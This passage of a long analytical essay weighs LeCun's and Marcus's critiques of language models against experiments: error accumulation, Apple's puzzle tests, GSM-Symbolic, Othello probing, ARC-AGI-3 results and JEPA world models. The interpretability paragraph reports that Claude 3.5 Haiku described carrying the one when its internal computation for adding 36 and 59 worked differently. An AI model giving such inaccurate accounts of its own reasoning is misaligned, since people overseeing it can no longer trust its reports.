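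Zhao looks instead at repeated runs of the same task. If an agent failed through random slips, it would often succeed on one run and fail on the next. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore seem to come from tasks that the agent can't do, and repeating or voting won't fix those. For five leading models in METR's first data release, Zhao's estimates suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Whether the failure rate rises or falls is still unknown, so the time-horizon data neither confirm nor refute the idea that errors accumulate.

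Accumulating errors are evidence of inefficiency, because the checks, repeated attempts and smaller steps they require make long tasks expensive. Errors also compound in any other machine that works in steps, including LeCun's planner, whose predictions drift further from reality with each step.

### Cases unlike the training data

Marcus's argument about distribution shift, the difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is used on, began in 1998 with networks that copied binary numbers. He trained one only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it 1111, it produced 1110.

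The reason lies in how training changes a connection. The size of each change is

Δw = −η · δ · x

where η is a small constant, δ measures the error at the output and x is the value coming in. The last input digit was 0 in every example, so x = 0 and the change was always zero. However many even numbers the network saw, the connections from that digit kept their random starting values, while the last output learned to stay at 0. The connections that copied the other digits were no help, because each output had its own.

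The network's output was consistent with its training data. There are eight even four-digit binary numbers, and two rules fit all of them: "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0". People choose the first because they expect simple rules to hold everywhere. Nothing in Marcus's network favored that rule, and making the network bigger or training it for longer on the same examples would not have changed this. The argument proves that this network could not have learned to copy every number from those examples.

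The proof does not apply to modern language models, partly because they train on far wider data, which include odd numbers. This solves the odd-number case, but other cases still fall outside the data, and both Marcus and LeCun insist that no collection of examples covers every question people will ask. Transformers also use the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying one item can apply to the others.

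The third difference is in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described parts of a transformer that they called induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, induction heads raise the probability of B. They do this even in random sequences of tokens that the model has never seen before, so the model has learned, from training alone, an operation that works on any token. This is close to what Marcus means by a variable. It doesn't show that models learn every rule in this form, and a model could copy perfectly and still fail at long multiplication.

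A language model can also create its own distribution shift. In pretraining it predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this exposure bias. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly errors can accumulate in any system that learns only by imitating an expert. If the system makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as εT² instead of εT, because one error can lead to situations the expert never demonstrated. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. The usual remedy is to train the system on situations its own actions lead to. Reinforcement learning does this, which may be why the thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' study could ignore a history full of wrong totals.

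Every learning system faces the problem of distribution shift, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. LeCun told Manyika that, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. That limit applies equally to a world model that learns from video and to a human brain. Distribution shift therefore doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible or inefficient to reach with today's language models. It is more useful to ask how often these models learn the rule that people would have chosen, which only experiments can answer.

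### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's third argument is that text contains too little information about the world. He illustrates it by comparing a language model with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and if each carries one byte per second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

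A large language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By Yann LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount of data through vision, although a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the model's training text.

The arithmetic is right, but the rate per fibre is uncertain. In March 2024, LeCun assumed ten bytes per second and a smaller collection of text, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model. The lower rate has better support, because in 2006 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about ten million bits per second, or a little over one byte per second per fibre.

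A bigger problem is that bytes measure how much data a channel carries, not how much a learner gets from it. A child sees the same few rooms most of the time, both eyes see nearly the same scene, and each moment looks much like the one before. LeCun replies that a system needs this redundancy because it can learn by prediction only if some parts of its data help to predict others. That is a fair point about learning, but it undermines the comparison. A child staring at a blank wall still adds two million bytes per second to the total. LeCun's own design also tries to discard most of the detail in an image, such as the movement of leaves, so his count includes much that he wants a machine to ignore.

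Text is the opposite, because people have already condensed the information in it. The sentence "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" is less than 40 bytes long. The optic nerves carry that much data in about 20 millionths of a second, and nobody could learn the fact by looking for that long. But reading alone can't teach someone to ride a bicycle.

People who have been blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, but they learn to speak, reason and plan like everyone else. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that blind and sighted adults even reason similarly about colour. For instance, both groups expect two examples of a natural kind to share a colour more often than two cars do. General intelligence therefore doesn't require vision. But no human has ever learned from text alone. Blind children still touch things,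 hear them and move about, so their example doesn't show that text would be enough.

Leading AI models increasingly learn from more than text. Google has trained its Gemini models on images, audio and video as well as text since 2023, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o in 2024. According to Brown University, LeCun said there that developers of language models tend to ignore images, video and audio, which was truer in 2022 than in 2026. Video is also plentiful, since people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about half an hour. But a model trained on recorded video sees only what others did, whereas a child who pushes a cup off the table learns the effect of her own action.

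The argument from bytes therefore mainly supports reading (a), the claim about text alone, which few developers dispute. It doesn't prove that text alone can't be enough, except perhaps for physical skills. It does suggest that language models learn inefficiently, though word counts show this more clearly than byte counts. A child hears perhaps 10 to 50 million words by the age of four, while a model trains on roughly a million times as many. Adding video to a language model's training doesn't explain how the child learns from so few.

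### A fixed amount of computation, and no search

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Longer preceding text requires more arithmetic, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. LeCun objects that such a system uses as much computation on a hard question as on an easy one, when it should keep searching until it finds a good answer.

Mathematicians have made the first half of this objection precise. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Someone swaps the first and third, giving CBADE, then the second and fifth, giving CEADB, and continues for thousands of swaps. An observer needs to remember only the current order, but each order depends on the one before. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that must answer at once, with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision, can solve only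 problems that split into a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. The cup problem isn't one of them, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Adding layers raises the number of swaps a model can follow but doesn't remove the limit.

Chain of thought removes this limit, because a model that writes down the order after each swap needs only one small step for each new line. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cup swaps, if it writes intermediate tokens in proportion to the input length. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a problem that remains practical to solve as it grows.

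Sinha and colleagues measured the practical effect by asking models to add the values of many dictionary words in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest openly available models of 2025, couldn't reliably add more than six. With one, DeepSeek's R1 passed 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. The researchers point out that a machine can in principle add numbers in parallel, so the theorem doesn't explain the weak results. Such shortcuts are evidently hard for models to learn.

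The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The chain can also be very long. A thousand swaps at ten tokens each take 10,000 tokens, and one uncorrected error anywhere will spoil the result. Using a chain to answer the fourth argument therefore makes a model more exposed to the first.

LeCun's point about search is correct for a model that answers directly, because no part of the model compares alternatives. But a model using a chain of thought can propose a solution, test it, reject it and go back. By the same theorem, it can in principle carry out any search that a computer can finish in polynomial time. Some searches take far longer, such as checking every route through a large group of cities, but these are impractical for every known kind of machine, including the one LeCun wants to build.

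LeCun also prefers searching in a continuous space to searching among words, and here he has identified a real bottleneck. For each token, a transformer's last layer may hold 4,000 numbers, or 64,000 bits at the usual 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys fewer than 17 bits. The model can still use its earlier internal states, but the results of its later layers reach its first layers only through the chosen token.

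In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, working with Meta, tried feeding the whole list of numbers back into the model as its next input instead of turning it into a word. The list could represent several possible next steps at once, and on logic problems that required search, the modified model did better than one that wrote out its chain of thought. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the experiment shows only that the idea can work, though it suggests that searching in a continuous space might require only modifying the transformer. Fixed computation thus prevents a model that has to answer at once from solving some problems, but only makes a model that can write out its reasoning less efficient.

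## Controlled tests of language models

Controlled tests help measure how often a language model learns the rule that a person would have chosen. They change one thing at a time, such as the length of a puzzle or the names in a question. A model that has learned the general method should handle changes that don't affect the method. How often this happens can't be worked out from theory, and published exams can't measure it because their questions, or similar ones, may be in the training data.

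### Apple's puzzles

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. One possible reason is that the models had met the older questions in training. The researchers therefore turned to four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

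- In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

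The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without a chain of thought, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, using a program to check every move. On small puzzles, the versions without a chain of thought did at least as well as those with one. On medium-sized puzzles, the chain of thought helped. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

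As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models' chains of thought became shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, didn't help. The length of the solution also didn't reliably predict where a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing. It failed the three-pair version of River Crossing, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seldom been trained on them.

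Marcus, who had been making a similar argument since 1998, called the study "a knockout blow". He wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that even the latest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably".

### Objections and replications

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, found that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions of River Crossing that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues then limited the puzzle to five pairs and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

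Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short. One wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a full solution with 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not with 13 (81,910 tokens). Apple dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

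When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps. That objection is fair if the question is how a model reasons by itself, but reading (b) is about language models with tools, so a correct program counts as a solution. Marcus dismissed Lawsen's reply as an error-ridden joke written by AI, but that doesn't address the fact that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve.

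In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answers explained models' failures on Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three.

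The larger puzzle is easier than it looks because its long solution repeats one simple routine. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 99 trips over and 98 back. Five pairs with three seats need far fewer trips, but very few sequences work, so the model has to search for one. Solution length alone therefore doesn't explain why models fail.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a breakdown of reasoning. They suggest that a transformer's attention is slightly imprecise, that the imprecision builds up over a long task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula depends on the length of the task c, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two such directions, the accuracy is

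a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

With r = 0.0001, a model is right 98% of the time at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, this smooth curve would look like a sudden collapse over three disks if plotted against the number of disks.

The formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including a Tower of Hanoi with relabelled disks, though it failed completely in one case. The fit is good evidence that small errors can produce a collapse, but it doesn't prove that they caused the one Apple reported. Apple had run DeepSeek's R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still collapsed at eight disks. That rules out unlucky sampling but not imprecise attention, which would be present with or without randomness. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind,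 which makes two of the three models he and Raju tested.

Newer models also fail once puzzles get large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, among them Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Past a certain difficulty, accuracy often fell by more than half. They argue that a system that really reasoned would get worse gradually, while one that matched patterns would collapse. But they acknowledge that errors accumulate. If each move in the Tower of Hanoi is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a perfect solution is 77% with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, so a sudden drop can't distinguish the two kinds of system. The paper also gives sizes for closed models that the companies haven't published, which is a reason for some caution.

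Models from 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long, exact procedures by themselves. This supports Marcus's advice to use conventional algorithms for such work. This limitation is weak evidence for reading (b), since the same models could write the algorithm, and the small model that solved the 20-disk puzzle was given the strategy and voting corrected its errors.

### School mathematics with the details changed

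Iman Mirzadeh and several of the same Apple researchers had published a simpler test, GSM-Symbolic, in October 2024. It was based on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems that many models had probably seen in training. The researchers turned 100 of those problems into templates, then changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions.

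Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. According to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

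*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) casts doubt on part of that conclusion. It repeated the test of changed names and numbers on 20 of the original models. All the new versions come from only 100 problems, and some are much harder than others, so poor results on a few problems can look like a general weakness. After allowing for this, the paper found a significant change in performance for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

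For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under each of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution. Długosz and colleagues therefore think different models fail for different reasons, such as poor arithmetic or losing track of which number belongs to which object. They did not repeat the irrelevant-clause test, where the drops had been largest.

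*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and did include distracting text. Performance collapsed with that text only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. GSM-Symbolic was a fair criticism of many models in 2024, but it provides little evidence about the leading ones now.

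### Looking for a world model inside the network

Correct answers don't show how a model reached them, so some researchers have looked inside the network for the world model that LeCun and Marcus say is missing.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The training data were lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", with no board and no rules. After the model had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 tries. The researchers then removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy on the rest. It did almost as well on the removed games, so it hadn't simply memorised sequences.

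The researchers used a probe to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier, and this one took the network's internal numbers as input and predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. It was wrong on about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter for a network with random weights. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a flipped disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white.

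Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2025, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions very accurately. According to Newton, the force behind these paths is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the transformer a little extra training to predict forces, and it did badly. They then used software to search for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formula was different for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's. The transformer was in a position like Kepler's, who could describe the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

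Vafa and colleagues call this an inductive-bias test, because it looks at which rule a system falls back on when the data leave several open. It works in three steps:

1. Choose the world model the network is supposed to have learned, such as the position of every disc on the board.
2. Train the network briefly on a few examples of a new task that depends only on that world model.
3. See how it extends those examples. If two different lists of moves lead to the same board, it should treat them alike.

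In this test, transformers trained on Othello tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were in different places. This is compatible with Li's result. A network can represent the whole board and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns something new, because its training only required it to predict those moves.

Probing combined with an intervention can show that a network has certain information and uses it for the task it was trained on, but not that it would use the information for anything else. An inductive-bias test addresses that question, but the extra training changes the network, so a poor result may partly reflect how the researchers did that training. The orbit model was also far from a modern language model, which has been trained on physics textbooks and can write down Newton's law. However, Vafa and colleagues ran a similar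 test on three leading language models, giving them some of the forces and asking for the rest, and the models' answers didn't follow Newton's law either. Evidently, a model that can state a law won't necessarily apply it where it's relevant.

Researchers have also identified some of the steps a commercial language model uses to produce answers. In March 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Part of the network represented Texas, although the prompt didn't mention it. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, a method that also worked on new numbers. When asked how it had added them, the model instead described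 carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Vafa's results support the criticism that training to predict the next token can reward a partial internal model that works for that purpose but fails for others. The broader claim that language models have no internal model of anything is too strong. LeCun's systems also learn by prediction, so they could develop partial models too.

### How the ARC tests measure novelty

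The ARC tests assess generality by giving a system problems that are supposed to be new to it. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In an invented example, shapes with one hole turn red and shapes with two holes turn green. The real puzzles often combine several rules, and every square of the answer has to be right.

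Ordinary people averaged 60% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% in 2026, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with turn-based games and gave no instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and every game proved solvable. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system that tries everything until something works may finish a level, but it will look inefficient by this measure.

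Every leading model scored below 1% at first, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. With the foundation's standard harness, scores then rose as follows:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

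GPT-5.6 Sol's failures help explain the later jump. Alberto writes that the model almost always figured out how a game worked, including one in which pieces had to be set aside until needed. It lost because it couldn't combine what it had learned into a long plan. Alberto guessed that better memory and software around the model would now help more than extra intelligence.

Astra's results bear him out to a large extent. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning:

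| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, according to The Next Web. Difficulty in keeping track of a long game therefore accounted for much of what had looked like a lack of intelligence.

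In a run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These figures count only its actions in the games, not the enormous amount of text it had trained on or the electricity it used. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The foundation also read the notes that Astra chose to carry forward. One of them, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. Others linked each control to its place on the screen or listed the next few changes to a mechanism in order. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models.

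### What Astra's games mean for LeCun and Marcus

In April 2026 LeCun said that almost no AI agents could predict the outcomes of their actions. Five months later, a system built on a language model did this in unfamiliar games and used the predictions to plan. It wrote its plans in symbols, whereas LeCun expects good planning to require searching an abstract continuous space. Astra's hidden reasoning may contain something closer to that kind of search, but outsiders can't inspect it.

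These results don't affect his claim about the physical world. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and nothing in them resembles leaves in the wind or a glass slipping from a gripper. So the results are evidence against the general claim that language models can't build or use a world model, but they don't show whether these models can build one from noisy video.

For Marcus, the novelty of the games matters more than the symbols. He has argued for years that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data, and Astra succeeded on games it shouldn't have seen. If OpenAI didn't train it on similar games, its success is the best evidence so far against his argument. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums user gleem quotes Marcus as writing that Astra "looks to be pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested "a genuine advance".

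OpenAI went much further and used the 99.9% score to announce the era of AGI. People shared that score alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the lower figure came from the standard harness. The Next Web points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI also changed five of its published test results after the launch. For instance, it changed Astra's reported rate of made-up answers on an internal test from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. In independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work, but worse by about as much on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

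ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI. It had said when it released the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterward. ARC Prize thinks Astra has shown that it can efficiently work out causes and effects in a new setting and reach goals without instructions, but only in games with fixed rules.

Forrester agrees with Marcus that Jensen Huang of Nvidia never defined AGI when he declared its arrival, but accuses Marcus of shifting the standard too. Marcus helped write one definition of AGI, then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which seem closer to a description of superintelligence. The accusation is partly fair. Marcus can say that Astra isn't AGI without contradicting himself, but forecasters can't tell what would change his mind unless he keeps to one definition.

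### What a failure or a pass can show

A model's failure is evidence about that model, and later models may not fail in the same way. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander observed that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. His *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply that models had become more likely to get any given example right but the underlying problem remained. Both can be right, because fixing a list of examples doesn't prove that a model has learned the general rule. But if new models fix each list within a few months, the underlying problem becomes less important for what the systems can do. A failure that persisted across several generations of models, on fresh examples and with tools allowed, would be much better evidence for reading (b) than any of Apple's results.

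A pass can overstate how general a model's skill is. A reader commented under Alberto's article that companies beat such tests by training on large collections of similar games they create. ARC Prize doesn't publish its test games, but a company can still imitate the public ones. Outsiders don't know how much of this OpenAI did. Astra's skill would still be real if it had trained on similar games, since it had to work out each new game, but the skill might not extend to a different kind of problem.

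Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model is equally likely to have a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks or only a talent for games like these. She gives a model with the general ability a 90% chance of passing the test, and one with the narrower talent a 60% chance. A pass would raise her probability that the model has the general ability from 50% to only 60%, while a failure would lower it to 20%. To learn more from a pass, she would need a test in an unfamiliar format, designed after the model's training ended, so that the narrower talent would seldom be enough.

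## Controlled tests of the proposed alternatives

A weakness in language models is a reason to expect a new paradigm only if another kind of system does better on the tasks they do poorly. Researchers have run controlled tests of designs like those LeCun and Marcus recommend. Most of these tests use small models, short tasks or simulations, but several compare the new design directly with a competing one.

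### Videos of impossible events

Psychologists who study infants show them pairs of scenes, one of which is physically impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. A baby who knows that objects go on existing tends to look longer at the impossible scene. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, called violation of expectation, to V-JEPA, a video model from LeCun's group at Meta.

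The researchers gave V-JEPA the first frames of a video, had it predict the representation of the frames that followed, and measured the error. They counted V-JEPA as correct if its error was larger for the impossible video than for the possible one, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On a private set of IntPhys videos, it did at least as well as people recruited online. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than networks with random weights. The same was true of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two language models that accept video.

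The comparison with VideoMAEv2 supports LeCun's preference for predicting in an abstract space, although the two models also differed in their training data. The comparison with the language models is harder to interpret because they can't be scored on prediction error. The researchers instead asked them which video was impossible, and a model may fail to report something it represents internally. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't prove that language models or pixel predictors can't learn intuitive physics.

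V-JEPA detected when objects vanished or changed shape, but it performed close to chance when objects collided or passed through each other. It also processed only three or four seconds of video at a time.

A smaller version still scored over 70% after training on only 128 hours of unique video, about what the four-year-old in LeCun's example sees in 12 days. But training always ran through the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model must have seen those hours about 2,000 times, and a child gets no such repetition. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises a similar doubt about learning from watching alone.

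### A robot arm that plans with V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had learned mostly by watching could also act. They trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The clips included failures, and the training used no labels for what the arm was trying to do.

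A person sets the goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the photograph. It then samples again around those, for ten rounds in all, and the arm carries out the result. Choosing each movement takes 16 seconds, and the software plans only one movement ahead.

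The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Their main baseline was Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded movements. Each model had ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
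| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 placed the cup 16 times out of 20 and Octo three times, a difference too large to be luck. But the version of Octo in this test has only 93 million parameters, so size may explain some of the gap. Oddly, V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, although placing it requires a grasp.

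The extra photographs in the placing tasks may be the reason. For those tasks, people gave the model three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The software switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of movements. People had therefore already divided the task into stages, which LeCun wants the upper level of his system to do.

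Assran and colleagues acknowledge that accumulating errors, LeCun's complaint about language models, also limit how far ahead V-JEPA 2 can plan. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. The results show that a JEPA can learn enough from video to guide short movements in a new room, which is still far short of clearing a dinner table at the first attempt, as a ten-year-old can.

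### The JEPA models of 2026

Later work has made training these models more stable and much less compute-intensive. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), used the SIGReg penalty from LeJEPA to train an encoder and predictor together. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor.

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks against two other models that plan in a representation space. DINO-WM uses an encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, while PLDM, like LeWorldModel, learns everything from scratch.

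- In Push-T, the system pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. LeWorldModel did best.
- In Reacher, it moves an arm with two joints into a given position. LeWorldModel did best here too.
- In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube in three dimensions. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel.
- In Two-Room, it moves between two rooms to reach a target. Both rivals did better, although this is the easiest of the four.

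Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg caused the poor result in Two-Room. Very little varies in that task, but SIGReg penalizes representations that don't spread out equally across 192 dimensions.

LeWorldModel's main advantage is speed. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finishes in under a second. By contrast, success rates have barely improved, according to *UniJEPA* (2026), which compares four models on planning:

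| Model | Year | Planning success | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 2024 | 74.6% | 12× |
| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | 71.2% | 8× |
| LeWorldModel | 2026 | 68.9% | 48× |
| UniJEPA | 2026 | 75.8% | 44× |

The best 2026 model beat the 2024 model by about one percentage point. Faster planning is still useful, since a robot that takes 16 seconds over each movement is too slow for a kitchen. But greater speed on the same short tasks is weak evidence for LeCun's claim that this approach will reach abilities language models can't.

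Maes and colleagues acknowledge that their model plans only over short horizons and, like LeCun in 2022, suggest a hierarchy of models as the remedy. *H-JEPA* (October 2026) applies that idea by training a hierarchical world model end to end for visual planning.

LeCun's company has added little to the public evidence. When AMI Labs announced its billion-dollar funding round in March 2026, it had no product or research results, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that connects images with language. Its reported gain is also in efficiency. LeMagIT says it understands images about as well as the best models with two billion parameters while needing almost three times fewer decoding operations.

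### Rivals that generate video

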